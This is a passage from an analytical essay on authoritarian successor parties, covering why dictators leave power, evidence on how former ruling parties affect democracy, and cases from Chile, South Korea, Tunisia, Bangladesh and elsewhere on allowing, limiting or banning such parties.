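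The two findings are compatible because Albertus compared officials of regimes that left a constitution with officials of those that did not, whereas González and Prem compared the same group before and after democracy arrived. A constitution may improve an official's chances without preserving the income he had under the dictatorship. Companies employ former officials for their contacts, and a general's contacts lose value once his friends have left the ministries. The Chilean firms that were sold cheaply kept their new owners but replaced their political connections, so owning shares in a company was a much safer reward than serving on its board.

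### Whether money can replace votes

Income should appeal most to people who do not want office and do not expect a trial. The hypothetical dictator in the earlier examples valued a quiet retirement at 20. If a secure income raises this to 60 but he has no party, he still faces a 40 percent chance of punishment, so leaving is worth 0.4 × (−200) + 0.6 × 60 = −44. Staying is worth −20, so he stays. He would keep doing so unless retirement were worth at least 100, the value he puts on ruling.

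Money has much more effect when an outgoing ruler also has a party. When the party also helps him survive in office, staying is worth 40 and leaving without the income is worth only 22.8. With the income, leaving is worth 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × [0.1 × (−200) + 0.9 × 60] = 44.4, so he goes. But the margin is small, and he stays if he sees more than about a 20 percent chance that the new government will take the income away. A finance minister with the same preferences but no fear of prosecution would leave for the income alone, since 60 is more than 40.

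Baturo counted far more former leaders who stayed in politics than who went into business, whereas several of Pinochet's senior officials became businessmen. A commercial arrangement therefore seems to suit the ministers, bankers and managers around a ruler better than the ruler himself, although some leaders may have stayed in politics only because nobody offered them a company.

Outgoing rulers also need someone to defend their property. In Taiwan, for example, the KMT's assets were safe while it controlled the legislature but in danger within months of losing it. Deming similarly concluded that popular demands for redistribution in Latin America push former officials and business owners to unite behind a successor party. But owners do not always need a party of their own. In South Africa, the National Party dissolved in 2005, yet the elite that had ruled under apartheid kept most of its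 hold on the economy, according to *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*. The constitution protects property, the courts have upheld it, and a new black elite now has wealth to defend too.

Allies who have become rich may also keep their wealth but stop defending the ruler who enriched them. Ford and colleagues distinguish cronies, who depend on a patron, from oligarchs, who are rich enough to act without one. They saw Myanmar's biggest businessmen starting to become oligarchs after the privatisations, and they cite the similar case of Suharto, whose favoured tycoons eventually became independent of him.

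The evidence that visible wealth invites seizure is mixed. The idea fits the KMT, whose opponents campaigned against its businesses for years, and Yukos, a Russian oil company. In 1995 a bank run by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a former official of the communist youth league, won control of Yukos for just over US$300 million. By 2003 Yukos was worth more than US$20 billion, and Khodorkovsky was paying opposition parties. Police arrested him that October, and the state took most of the company. Other tycoons who had bought companies just as cheaply kept them, apparently because they did not challenge Vladimir Putin.

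Suharto's family does not fit this pattern as well, because it appears to have kept most of its notorious fortune. This may be partly because the money was spread across many companies, relatives and countries, while the KMT's main holdings were in two firms that a committee could name in a single order. Hiding money is also risky. In 2004, a US Senate investigation exposed Pinochet's secret accounts at Riggs Bank, which many Chileans were unwilling to excuse even though they had defended him over the killings under his rule.

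Taiwan's law suggests a further difficulty with including property in a bargain. The KMT kept the proceeds of the Chunghsing land because the committee could not show that the party had acquired the land for nothing or far too cheaply. Rulers who pay a fair price in an open sale are therefore much safer from later seizure, but they gain little from the purchase. A low price meant as the reward for leaving gives a later government its best argument for taking the property back.

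## Checking whether the party made exit likelier and democracy safer

Offering a dictator a successor party makes sense only if the offer helps to get him out and the country can tolerate the party afterwards. These are separate questions, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on the other. A party may behave well for decades after a transition without having influenced the dictator's decision to leave, or it may have persuaded him to leave and then damaged the democracy that followed.

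### Whether rulers with parties leave more often

Wright and Escribà-Folch used data on dictatorships in 108 countries between 1946 and 2002 to test their argument that parties protect the old elite. Rulers may create parties and legislatures because they are in trouble, so the analysis had to allow for influence in both directions. They found that legislatures made dictators more secure, whereas parties could make them less secure and made a transition to democracy more likely.

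One doubt is how to measure a party's strength. Kavasoglu's *Party Organizations and the Dynamics of Autocratic Rule* (2022) lists Wright and Escribà-Folch among the scholars who infer it from the type of regime. Kavasoglu preferred a survey in which experts rated whether each party made decisions collectively, how united its leaders were and how far its organisation reached. On his scale, the median ruling party scored 0.90 in party-based regimes, 0.06 under personalist dictators and −0.08 under military rule. The medians are in the expected order, but the groups overlap a great deal, and some personalist rulers had parties as strong as the typical one in a party-based regime.

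Kavasoglu used these ratings to study 161 ruling parties between 1970 and 2015. Their regimes changed 96 times. In 25 of these cases (26 percent), the sitting rulers had introduced the main democratic reforms. In the other 71, someone else forced the change, for example through a coup, mass protests, a civil war or an election the rulers had not expected to lose. He estimated that a stronger party made a regime less likely to end in a given year but, if it did end, made its rulers more likely to have led the way to democracy.

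These two effects work against each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime with a weak party has a 6 percent chance of ending each year, and that its rulers lead a democratic transition in a fifth of those cases. The chance of a voluntary exit is then 1.2 percent a year. If a strong party halves the chance of the regime ending, rulers must lead the transition in more than 40 percent of cases for a voluntary exit to become likelier. Kavasoglu's result is therefore good evidence that strong parties change how dictatorships end, but not that they make them end sooner. Miller reports in *Research Interests* that his own data on ruling parties since 1940 also show that they stabilise dictatorships.

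Rulers who plan to reform may strengthen their party first, so Kavasoglu also used an *instrument*, a variable that affects the supposed cause but has no other connection with the outcome. He chose the average strength of ruling parties in the same region, reasoning that neighbouring countries copy each other's institutions. Eastern Europe shows the problem with this choice. Communist parties were the strongest in his data, and the Soviet Union had imposed many of them. When it stopped supporting them in 1989, the prospects for democracy changed across the whole region at once, however well organised any one party was.

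Neither study measures what the rulers expected to happen to them. A strong party might produce reform simply because its leaders can agree on a plan and make members follow it, and Kavasoglu gives this explanation some weight. A better test would be whether dictators become more willing to leave after seeing a neighbouring country's former ruling party win back power. Parties plausibly encourage rulers to leave, but the statistics do not yet establish that the promise of protection is the reason.

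Such exits have also been the less common route to democracy. In Democracy Paradox's *Michael Miller on the Unexpected Paths to Democratization*, Miller described the 139 transitions since 1800 that he studied for his book *Shock to the System*. About 100 closely followed a violent shock such as a coup or a civil war. In 37, an established ruling party allowed democratic elections and regained power under democracy. Ten fit both descriptions. Over roughly the last 20 years, the two routes have been about equally common.

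Miller treats the party's later victory as a sign that it expected to win when it gave up power. This leaves out confident rulers whose parties never regained power and includes some who were lucky, so the figure of 37 is only a rough guide to how many rulers left because they expected to win.

### What happens to democracy when the party succeeds

The best-known statistical evidence that these parties do harm also comes from Miller, whose *Don't Call It a Comeback* (2019) followed 84 former ruling parties through 2015. After 41 transitions since 1940, the former ruling party survived and won power again. That is close to Loxton's share of countries, although Miller covers a longer period and counts only parties that had ruled.

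The parties that succeeded had broad experience of making policy, a strong organisation and achievements to point to. They also did better where democratic institutions put new parties and politicians at a disadvantage. Miller concludes that success comes from carrying a ruling party's advantages into democracy, in contrast to theories that emphasise radical reinvention. Poland's former communists kept such advantages and also radically reinvented themselves. The finding about institutions is awkward for someone designing a handover, because a party that wins under rules that disadvantage newcomers has a strong reason to defend those rules.

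Miller then found that the old party's success made democracy less likely to survive and lowered its quality. Comparing countries directly could not have shown this, because an old ruling party wins more easily where courts are weak and journalists are timid, and democracy would be fragile there even without the party. Miller therefore also used an instrumental variable to isolate the part of a party's success that does not come from the weakness of its country's democracy.

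Finding a sound instrument is hard here. It has to predict success well, and with only 84 parties a weak prediction can give wildly inaccurate results. It must also affect democracy only through the party's success, which no statistical test can fully confirm. Most of the obvious candidates fail this condition:

- Rules that hold back new parties weaken the rest of the opposition too.
- Economic growth under the dictatorship helps the old party, but it also leaves a richer country, and rich democracies tend to last longer.
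- A nationwide organisation can bring out voters, but officials can also use it to intimidate them.

An instrumental-variable estimate also applies only to parties whose fortunes the instrument changed, and these may differ from the party a negotiator is dealing with. Miller's result is important evidence, but it cannot settle the question alone.

Deming found a similar pattern in Latin America. The more influence and access to government successor parties had, the lower the quality of democracy. This held after he allowed for the party's earlier organisation, surviving institutions of the dictatorship and a weak opposition. But Deming also argues that the old elite rallies to its party when it feels threatened. Democracy is often already in trouble at such times, so the trouble may explain some of the party's influence.

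Other research suggests that parties differ widely from the average. Grzymala-Busse found the link between a party's reinvention and healthier competition in data from post-communist Europe, Africa, Asia and Latin America. Self and Hicken (2020), in *Authoritarian Legacies and Democratic Party Building*, found that parties' level of institutionalisation (how stable and well organised they were) under a dictatorship shaped their level after democratisation.

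### Why the old elite might need a strong party

Loxton calls the effects of successor parties on democracy double-edged. The parties can obstruct trials and truth commissions, as Chile's UDI did. They can also help remnants of the dictatorship survive, including local strongholds. Mexico's PRI, for example, lost the presidency in 2000 but kept governing the State of Mexico, the country's most populous state, until 2023. At worst, they can lead the country back into dictatorship.

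Loxton also lists ways these parties can help democracy. They can give voters stable choices, and their success may encourage dictators elsewhere to risk elections. They can also bring "spoilers" into democratic politics, people with enough money or armed support to wreck a democracy that offers them nothing. In *Authoritarian Vestiges in Democratic Regimes*, Loxton (2021) highlights this benefit and the creation of a viable opposition. He sees no such benefit in local authoritarian strongholds, so a negotiator could accept the party and still insist on free elections in every province.

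The argument about spoilers has a longer history. Daniel Ziblatt, a political scientist at Harvard, studied the parties of Europe's old elites in *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017). Loxton notes that Ziblatt regards these parties as "the authoritarian successor parties of the first wave". Ziblatt argues that landowners and other privileged groups accepted democracy where they had a conservative party strong enough to win elections.

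In Britain, the Conservatives built local associations, hired professional agents and recruited many volunteers in the late 19th century. They won elections even as more working men gained the vote, so their supporters had much less reason to resist the change. Germany's conservatives relied on officials, farmers' lobbies and an unequal voting system in Prussia, and never built a similar organisation. After their main party lost votes in 1928, the media owner Alfred Hugenberg took it over and moved it further to the right. In January 1933 he joined Adolf Hitler's first cabinet.

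The comparison has limits. Britain had a much longer parliamentary history than Germany, which had lost a world war and suffered two economic disasters. Britain's Conservatives also came from a constitutional monarchy, not from a junta that had killed thousands of people, and even they backed armed resistance to Irish home rule shortly before 1914.

Ziblatt's case for giving the old elite a strong party is compatible with Miller's finding that the party's success is harmful. The party Ziblatt describes protects democracy by giving the elite a fair chance in elections and keeping extremists out of the party's leadership, and it can do both while regularly losing. The safest case would be a party organised well enough to control its radicals and hope for victory, under rules that let its opponents beat it.

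### When the alternative is no transition

A successor party may make democracies weaker on average and still increase the number that last. Suppose there are 100 dictatorships. The table, again with invented numbers, shows what happens to them over the next ten years, depending on whether their rulers can expect to have a successor party and what they use it for.

| Situation | Become democracies | Democracies that last |
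|---|---|---|
| Rulers have no party | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| A party makes rulers readier to leave | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| A party mainly helps rulers to stay | 15 | 9 (60%) |

In the second row each democracy is less likely to last than in the first, but eight more of them last. At a 60 percent survival rate, the party does more good than harm if it raises the number of transitions to at least 27. In the third row the party prevents transitions and also makes the democracies that do emerge less likely to last. Kavasoglu's finding that strong parties keep dictatorships in place makes this a real possibility.

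The second row could also mislead a researcher who looked only at democracies. The party might make no difference to the 20 countries that would have democratised anyway, 16 of which remain democracies. It might also lead 20 more countries, with stubborn rulers and poor prospects, to democratise, and eight of those democracies might last. The overall survival rate would then fall from 80 to 60 percent, although the party had harmed no democracy. Using an instrumental variable for the party's success does not remove this problem, because the sample still includes only countries where a transition took place.

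Miller's conclusions depend on the comparison he makes. In his article, he finds that a new democracy does better if the old ruling party does badly. In his interview with Democracy Paradox, he said that transitions led by ruling parties were smoother and produced healthier, more durable democracies than those that followed violent shocks. After a coup or civil war, the same armed factions usually remain and still hate each other. He accepted that many people would be disappointed to see the old rulers in office, but thought the bargain was "on balance worth it" because it avoided violence.

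A negotiator therefore needs a realistic estimate of what would happen without the party. If a united, peaceful opposition is about to force the ruler out, a generous deal achieves little and may burden the new democracy for decades. A deal is much more valuable if the likely alternatives are another decade of dictatorship or a civil war. Rulers know this, so they have good reason to exaggerate how long they could stay in power.

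### Dictators who returned in person

Joaquín Balaguer ruled the Dominican Republic as an authoritarian president from 1966 to 1978. When early results in the 1978 election favoured the opposition, soldiers stopped the count. Balaguer conceded under pressure from the United States, but the electoral board awarded his party enough disputed seats to control the Senate. He won the presidency again in 1986. In 1994 he claimed victory by about 22,000 votes after thousands of opposition supporters had found their names missing from the electoral rolls. Under a deal with the opposition, he served only two more years and accepted a ban on consecutive terms.

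In Madagascar, Didier Ratsiraka took power in 1975 and lost it in a free election in 1993. Parliament impeached his successor, and Ratsiraka narrowly won the 1996 election. A 1998 referendum gave the president more power. When his rival Marc Ravalomanana claimed outright victory in the December 2001 election, Ratsiraka refused to yield, and for months the country had two governments. His supporters blockaded the capital and blew up bridges before he fled to France in July 2002.

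Daniel Ortega, the Sandinista leader, did the most lasting damage. He lost the elections of 1990 and 1996, then made a pact with a conservative president, Arnoldo Alemán, that lowered the share of votes needed to win. He lost again in 2001 but won in 2006 with 38 percent, a smaller share than in 1990. Judges loyal to him lifted the ban on consecutive terms in 2009. His security forces and their allies killed more than 300 people during protests in 2018, and the authorities jailed his main rivals before the election of 2021. Constitutional changes in 2025 made his wife, Rosario Murillo, co-president.

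All three men returned to power by winning elections, and the problems for democracy came later, when they had to risk losing again. Their parties also depended heavily on them. In an ordinary party, an ambitious minister can hope to replace a leader who goes too far, but Ortega had driven out or marginalised most of the Sandinistas who might have tried to replace him.

Other former dictators behaved much better. Benin's Mathieu Kérékou won two elections and left in 2006, when the constitution barred him from running again. Bolivia's Hugo Banzer, elected in 1997, resigned in 2001 because he had cancer, and his vice-president finished the term. Suriname's Dési Bouterse lost the 2020 election and left office, even though a court had convicted him of murder the year before. A party led by a former dictator is a reason for caution, but it does not make a democratic reversal inevitable.

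Elected leaders without roots in a dictatorship can also damage democracy. Hungary's democracy declined after 2010 under Fidesz, a party founded by anti-communist students. Loxton considers populism a greater cause of such declines than successor parties.

### Martial law in South Korea

For many years, South Korea was one of the best arguments for tolerating a successor party. Miller told Democracy Paradox in 2021 that the old ruling parties there and in Taiwan had on the whole governed reasonably democratically. But on the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, the first South Korean leader to do so since the military dictatorship. Yoon's People Power Party descends from the party of the dictator Chun Doo-hwan. Yoon accused the opposition of paralysing the government, banned all political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly.

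Members of the assembly climbed fences to get in. Within about three hours, 190 of the 300 had gathered, and all of them voted to end martial law. Yoon backed down before dawn. Only 18 of the 108 PPP members voted. Some of the absentees said they could not get into the building, while others had gone to the party's headquarters.

The opposition did not need the PPP's votes that night, because it had more than the required 151. But impeachment required 200 votes and the opposition had only 192, so eight PPP members had to vote against their party.

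| Vote | Votes needed | Result | PPP members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| End martial law, 4 December | 151 | 190 in favour, passed | 18 |
| First impeachment vote, 7 December | 200 | Failed because only 195 members voted | Unknown; three took part |
| Second impeachment vote, 14 December | 200 | 204 in favour, passed | At least 12 |

Han Dong-hoon, the party's leader, opposed martial law from the start and supported the second impeachment motion. Two days after the motion passed, he resigned under pressure from his own party. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. The PPP's candidate lost the presidential election that June by 41 percent to 49, and the party accepted the result. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

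The party's origins do not explain much of Yoon's declaration of martial law. Yoon was a career prosecutor who joined the PPP only in 2021, and he had earlier helped to convict Park Geun-hye, a former president from the same party. The dictatorship had ended more than 36 years before, and most of the party's politicians seem to have known nothing of his plan. Their conduct afterwards is more troubling, because most of them tried to keep him in office and they had enough seats to delay his impeachment by a week.

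The army's conduct also mattered. Some commanders later testified that they were ordered to drag members out of the chamber but did not do so. Officers in Myanmar, where the generals expected to gain from a coup, had obeyed their orders.

### Signs to look for in a party

Before a successor party governs, observers can fairly easily tell whether it has lost an election and accepted defeat, has armed force at its disposal, is defending reserved powers, or has a former dictator as its leader. The table compares six parties, each at a particular election.

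| Party and election | Earlier defeat it accepted | Armed force or reserved powers | Former dictator as leader | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's KMT, 2008 | 2000 | No | No | Left office after losing in 2016 |
| Bolivia's ADN, 1997 | 1985 | No | Yes | Left office in 2002 |
| Balaguer's party, 1986 | 1978 | No | Yes | Fraud in 1994, then a negotiated exit |
| Nicaragua's Sandinistas, 2006 | 1990 | No | Yes | Return to dictatorship |
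| Myanmar's USDP, 2020 | 2015 | Yes | No | Coup by the army |
| South Korea's PPP, 2022 | 2017 | No | No | Failed attempt at martial law |

All six parties had accepted one defeat, so that alone does not distinguish the good outcomes from the bad. The terms on which a party left office are more informative. Balaguer's party kept the Senate through disputed seats, and Myanmar's generals kept their veto. The Sandinistas gave up the presidency in 1990, but Ortega's brother Humberto commanded the army until 1995. A much better test is whether a party accepts a second defeat after it has returned to office and had another chance to bend the rules.

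The test of civilian control over armed force is who can appoint and dismiss the commanders, regardless of the party's stated position. Armed force here includes private militias and party loyalists in the police. Votes in parliament are better evidence of the party's position on reserved powers than speeches, but they can also mislead. Chile's right, for example, agreed to abolish the unelected senators only once they had stopped helping it.

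If a former dictator leads the party, observers should find out whether its members could replace him by looking at who controls its money and nominations and what happened to the last person who challenged him. His age matters less than it may seem, since Joaquín Balaguer was 87 when he ran for president of the Dominican Republic in 1994.

The PPP would have passed all four tests in 2022, but the tests did not cover how its members would act when their own president broke the rules. In December 2016, when the assembly impeached Park over a corruption scandal, at least 62 of her party's 128 members voted to impeach her. Eight years later, after the PPP's president had sent soldiers into the assembly, 12 of the party's 108 members are known to have supported his impeachment.

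## Deciding whether to allow, limit or ban the party

The best evidence about a successor party is how it behaves after it has governed and lost, but a new government has to decide whether to allow, limit or ban the party years before that evidence exists. During negotiations, the decision also affects whether the old rulers will leave. If they have already fled, the new government does not need to persuade them to go and can give more weight to their victims. It still has to consider what the old rulers' supporters will do if they have no lawful way back into politics.

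Governments have tried at least six approaches, often in combination. The table runs from the mildest to the harshest.

| Approach | Case | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Free competition | Panama after 1989 | The old ruling party won the presidency in 1994 |
| Disclosure of past collaboration | Poland from 1997 | The former communists won 41 percent in 2001 |
| A bar on the former dictator's candidacy | Venezuela in 1973; Guatemala in the 1990s | One party faded; the other won without its founder |
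| Time limits on reserved powers | South Africa from 1994 | The old ruling party gave up its share of government early |
| Dissolving or banning the party | Tunisia and Egypt in 2011; Bangladesh in 2025 | A strong new party in Tunisia, a coup in Egypt, renewed violence in Bangladesh |
| Excluding members from public life | Albania in 1995 | The government used the law against its main rival |

### Letting the party compete

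Panama's new government let Noriega's old party run for office, but most of the regime's judges were replaced. *Accountability by Numbers* (Bates, Cinar and Nalepa 2019) cites a report that all nine Supreme Court judges resigned. The new court then replaced 13 of the 19 appeal judges, and about two-thirds of the 48 trial judges lost their posts. Hardly any of the newcomers had been a judge before.

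Panama's former ruling party won the presidency in 1994 and handed it over after losing in 1999. It had no friendly courts to help it stay in power, and no army, because the American invasion had destroyed Noriega's forces. Panama's approach is a useful model for a government that worries more about the party's hold on the state than about its support among voters, although inexperienced judges are a real drawback.

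### Disclosing who collaborated

Polish law requires people who hold or seek public office to declare whether they worked secretly for the communist security services. If a candidate admits it, officials print the admission on the ballot and let voters decide. A special institute checks denials against the secret police archives, and a candidate who lied faces a ten-year ban. Hungary and the Czech Republic went further and penalized the collaboration itself.

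Bates and colleagues collected data on measures of this kind in 84 countries that became democratic or came out of a civil war between 1946 and 2016. They separated three measures that earlier researchers had often grouped together. A *purge* removes a whole section of an institution, *vetting* judges people one by one, and a *truth commission* investigates past abuses. For each country they counted steps forward, such as passing a law, and steps back, such as a court striking down a law. A country's severity score is its steps forward divided by its total steps plus one, so five steps forward and none back give 5/6, or 0.83.

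Bates and colleagues compared these scores with experts' ratings of how far wealth determines political power. Countries with more severe vetting had a weaker link between wealth and political power. Raising the vetting score from zero to one was associated with an improvement of 0.72 on a five-point scale. The estimates for purges (0.56) and truth commissions (0.11) were not statistically significant. When they split vetting into two types, only the vetting of secret collaborators had a significant effect.

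Their explanation is that someone who knows a politician used to be an informer can demand favours for keeping quiet, and disclosure ends the threat. A former minister's career is already public, so it cannot be used for blackmail, and dismissing such people deprives the new government of their expertise. Ang and Nalepa (2019), in *Can Transitional Justice Improve the Quality of Representation in New Democracies?*, used the same dataset and found that disclosure reduces blackmail, except where it would badly damage dissidents who have become politicians.

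A cautious negotiator would have good reasons not to rely heavily on these results. The score counts legislative steps, not people, so a law that removes ten officials can score the same as one that removes ten thousand. Most countries that vetted secret collaborators were in eastern Europe, where communism had left relatively small differences in wealth, and the models adjust only for the time since the transition. The estimate for purges is not much smaller than the one for vetting, so the data do not show that purges have no effect. The link between wealth and power is only one aspect of democracy, and the study did not test whether disclosure makes rulers less willing to leave.

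Disclosure probably does not deter outgoing dictators much, because their role is already known and the vetting of secret collaborators typically peaks about ten years after a transition. Disclosure is more dangerous to them if the archives also contain evidence that prosecutors can use.

### Barring the former dictator

Marcos Pérez Jiménez ruled Venezuela from 1952 until a mass uprising forced him to flee in 1958. His followers founded the Nationalist Civic Crusade, which won 11 percent of the legislative vote in 1968. Pérez Jiménez won a Senate seat from exile, but the authorities stopped him from taking it because he was abroad and had not voted, as the law required.

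Venezuela's main parties feared that the former dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez might win the 1973 presidential election, so they amended the constitution to bar anyone whom a court had sentenced to more than three years in prison for crimes committed in public office. The amendment did not name him, but he had received about four years for embezzlement. His party's vote fell to about 4 percent that year and then to almost nothing. Loxton thinks the amendment contributed to the party's demise by removing its main appeal.

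Guatemala's constitution barred Efraín Ríos Montt from the presidency in the 1990s, when he was at the height of his popularity. His party, the FRG, ran Alfonso Portillo instead in 1999 and won the presidency and more than 40 percent of the legislative vote. Barring a founder from office can end a party that has little else to offer, but a party with broader support can find another candidate.

Guatemala barred Ríos Montt only from the presidency, so he could still hold the seat in Congress that shielded him from prosecution. This was bad for the victims of his rule, but it shows that negotiators can deny a ruler the top office without removing his legal protection.

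### Guarantees with an end date

In 1992 Joe Slovo, the leader of the South African Communist Party and an ally of the African National Congress (ANC), proposed giving the outgoing government temporary guarantees. The 1993 constitution adopted the idea. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim cabinet posts until 1999, and one with at least 80 could name a deputy president. The National Party won 82 seats in 1994, and its leader, F.W. de Klerk, became a deputy president. The cabinet was supposed to seek consensus, but the National Party could not veto its decisions.

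South Africa's "sunset clause", which protected the jobs of soldiers, police and civil servants, mattered because many of them could have obstructed or overthrown the new government. Albertus and Menaldo add that provinces could write their own constitutions, and that the old elite could use the provinces it ran, such as the Western Cape, to resist redistribution.

De Klerk took his party out of the government in mid-1996, soon after the assembly adopted a permanent constitution without power-sharing. The party's vote fell to 7 percent in 1999 and below 2 percent in 2004, but most of the people it had represented kept their property, and many kept their jobs.

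The fixed term gave the ANC a reason to accept arrangements it disliked, since it knew when they would end and would not have to fight later to remove them. Chile's constitution set no such date, and its unelected senators survived until 2005, by which time they had stopped helping the right. But South Africa's guarantees worked in unusually good conditions. The ANC was sure to win elections for years, so it could be generous at little risk, and the National Party's supporters had wealth and skills that the new government needed.

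### Dissolving the party: Tunisia and Egypt

Mass protests brought down Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia in January 2011 and Hosni Mubarak of Egypt the following month. Courts dissolved both ruling parties that spring. Tunisia also barred senior members of Ben Ali's party from the October election, but in 2014 its assembly narrowly rejected a proposal to extend the ban.

By then some of the old elite had a new party, Nidaa Tounes. Beji Caid Essebsi, a minister in earlier governments, had founded it in 2012 with other former officials. Loxton reports that Essebsi disowned Ben Ali, praised Habib Bourguiba, Tunisia's first president, and launched his presidential campaign at Bourguiba's mausoleum. In 2014 Nidaa Tounes won the most seats and Essebsi won the presidency.

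Egypt's old elite had voters but no comparable party. Islamist parties won about 70 percent of the seats in the first parliamentary election after Mubarak's fall, and his supporters won very few. Yet Ahmed Shafik, Mubarak's last prime minister, won 48 percent of the vote in the June 2012 presidential runoff, losing to Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood. The constitution adopted that December barred leaders of Mubarak's party from politics for ten years. In July 2013 the army overthrew Morsi after huge protests.

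The countries may have taken different paths because Tunisia's old elite could expect to win an election, while Egypt's had more reason to turn to the army. Tunisia had a similar crisis in 2013, after gunmen murdered two left-wing politicians. The opposition, including Nidaa Tounes, demanded that the Islamist-led government resign. The government resigned in January 2014, after talks led by the main trade union federation, and the opposition then won the election.

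Comparing Tunisia and Egypt cannot show that the party caused their different outcomes. Tunisia's army was small and had little experience of politics, whereas Egypt's generals had been powerful for sixty years and owned many businesses. Egypt had no trade union strong enough to mediate. Tunisia's Islamists had also just seen what happened to Morsi, which gave them a strong reason to compromise.

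Later events weaken the argument further. Nidaa Tounes governed with the Islamists it had campaigned against, which left disappointed voters with few established alternatives. It split within about a year of taking office and won only three of 217 seats in 2019. Kais Saied, a law professor with no party, won the presidency that autumn. He suspended parliament in July 2021, gave himself far greater powers in a new constitution the next year, and won re-election in 2024 with his main rivals in prison or off the ballot.

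Saied did not come from the old regime, so his takeover does not show a successor party restoring dictatorship. But because of it, Tunisia can no longer serve as an example of a successor party making democracy last. At most, the case shows that Nidaa Tounes helped Tunisia's democracy survive a crisis like the one in which Egypt's failed, and last about seven more years.

### Banning the party: Bangladesh

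Sheikh Hasina ruled Bangladesh for 15 years through the Awami League and fled to India in August 2024, after three weeks of protests in which 1,400 people died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh*. In May 2025 an interim government led by Muhammad Yunus banned all the party's activities until a special tribunal had tried the party and its leaders. DW reported that the government's law adviser said one reason was to protect plaintiffs and witnesses. The ban kept the party out of the election of 12 February 2026.

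The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) gained the most seats, and the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami gained the most ground:

| Party | Share of the vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| BNP | 49.97% | 209 |
| Jamaat-e-Islami | 31.76% | 68 |
| National Citizen Party, founded by leaders of the protests | – | 6 |

The seat counts are from DW (2026), published the day after the vote, and the vote shares are from The Financial Express' *BNP gets 49.97pc, Jamaat 31.76pc* (2026). Jamaat's previous best was 18 seats, in 1991, according to The Wire. A pollster told The Wire that among Awami League voters who had made up their minds, 33 percent intended to vote for the BNP and 13 percent for Jamaat. Turnout was 59 percent, down from about 87 percent in 2008, the last election widely regarded as fair. Some of the missing voters were probably Awami League supporters, but nobody knows how well the party would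 have done so soon after the killings.

Both winners have histories that bear on the ban. A military ruler, Ziaur Rahman, founded the BNP in 1978, and Loxton counts it as a successor party. The new prime minister, Tarique Rahman, is his son. With the last autocrat's party off the ballot, voters elected one founded by an earlier autocrat. Jamaat survived a long exclusion. It had lost its registration in 2013, and Hasina's government banned it outright days before falling.

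The temporary ban has since become harder to lift. In April 2026 the new parliament wrote it into law, including prohibitions on the party's rallies, press statements and online publicity. The opposition leader complained he had received the relevant document only minutes before the vote (Prothom Alo, *Anti-Terrorism (Amendment) Bill on ban of Awami League activities passed*, 2026). In July the home minister said the legal process would decide the party's fate (BSS, *AL's fate to be decided thru legal process*, 2026). By 18 November the prime minister was calling the party a terrorist group and promising to "crush" it (NewsNext, *PM vows to crush banned Awami League before it rises again*, 2026).

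Hasina, whom a Dhaka court had sentenced to death in her absence in 2025, had announced that she would come home in December. Arson and bomb attacks spread during November. After two local BNP leaders were killed in Narail, attackers burned homes linked to the Awami League, and the government sent 90 platoons of border guards to seven districts, according to The Indian Awaaz's *Bangladesh weighs constitutional amendment to permanently ban Hasina’s Awami League* (2026). ABC News' *2 dead, scores hurt in Bangladesh after ex-premier's announcement to end exile* (2026) reported that two Hasina supporters had died in a clash with supporters of the governing party. By 1 December the unrest had killed six people, according to Jeyaretnam's *Protests in Bangladesh Turn Deadly as Exiled Leader Plans Return* (2026). On 5 December Hasina was still abroad and continued to promise that she would return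 that month (Agence France-Presse's *Bangladesh's Hasina*, 2026).

The ban left Sheikh Hasina's supporters with no lawful way to campaign, and her death sentence gives her little to gain from restraint. But it would be too simple to blame only the ban, because her planned return set off the latest unrest and a legal Awami League might also have used violence or suffered it.

### Excluding the members

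A 1995 Albanian law barred former members of the communist leadership and parliament, and secret police informers, from government, parliament, the courts and the mass media. Bates and colleagues class it as vetting because it exempted people who had publicly broken with the official line. In practice, the governing Democrats used it to remove opposition candidates before the 1996 election, many of them from the formerly communist Socialist Party. Foreign observers condemned the election. The Socialists returned to power the following year, after the collapse of fraudulent investment schemes set off an armed revolt. The exclusion had made the election less fair but did not keep the Socialists out for long, and it did not cause the revolt.

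Latvia had the most severe purges in the dataset. People who had stayed active in the Soviet Communist Party in 1991 could not run for parliament, and the bans survived repeated court challenges. Latvia has nevertheless remained a democracy. In Iraq, by contrast, the American-led occupation dismissed senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party in 2003 and disbanded the army. Some of its officers joined the insurgency, and several later became commanders in Islamic State.

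The excluded Iraqis had weapons and military training, and their country was in chaos, while Latvia's excluded communists had lost their Soviet protectors. The danger of a backlash therefore depends more on whether the excluded people can fight than on how many there are. A government that cannot disarm the old regime's soldiers has good reason to keep paying them.

### What victims can claim

In November 2026 eight people wounded in Bangladesh's uprising asked the High Court to outlaw the Awami League permanently and freeze its assets, according to bdnews24.com's *July activists want Awami League outlawed as ‘terrorist group’* (2026). Their case deserves weight because, without a ban, survivors may have to watch the organisation that attacked them campaign in their streets, and witnesses may be afraid to testify while its local bosses are free to organise.

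A ban is still a blunt answer to that claim, because it penalises members who committed no crime and leaves their voters unrepresented, while the people who gave the orders may be safe abroad. Trials, witness protection and the removal of abusive commanders address the wrong more directly, but trials are hard to negotiate because they are what a ruler fears most.

South Africa tried to partly meet both demands. Its truth commission could grant amnesty to people who fully confessed to political crimes, while those who did not confess could still be prosecuted. The family of Steve Biko, an activist whom police had killed in custody, challenged the amnesty in the Constitutional Court in 1996 and lost. The state later prosecuted very few of those who had not received amnesty, so many families got neither a confession nor a trial.

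### Which limits rulers could accept

The earlier example of an invented dictator can show how much each limit weakens his reason to leave. Suppose a deal bars him from office but lets his party compete. If the party wins, he gets a quiet retirement worth 20 instead of an office worth 60, so leaving is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−2) = 6.8.

| Terms | Value of leaving | He leaves if his chance of surviving in office is below |
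|---|---|---|
| He and his party can both compete | 22.8 | 74% |
| His party can compete, but he cannot hold office | 6.8 | 69% |
| The new government dissolves his party | −68 | 44% |

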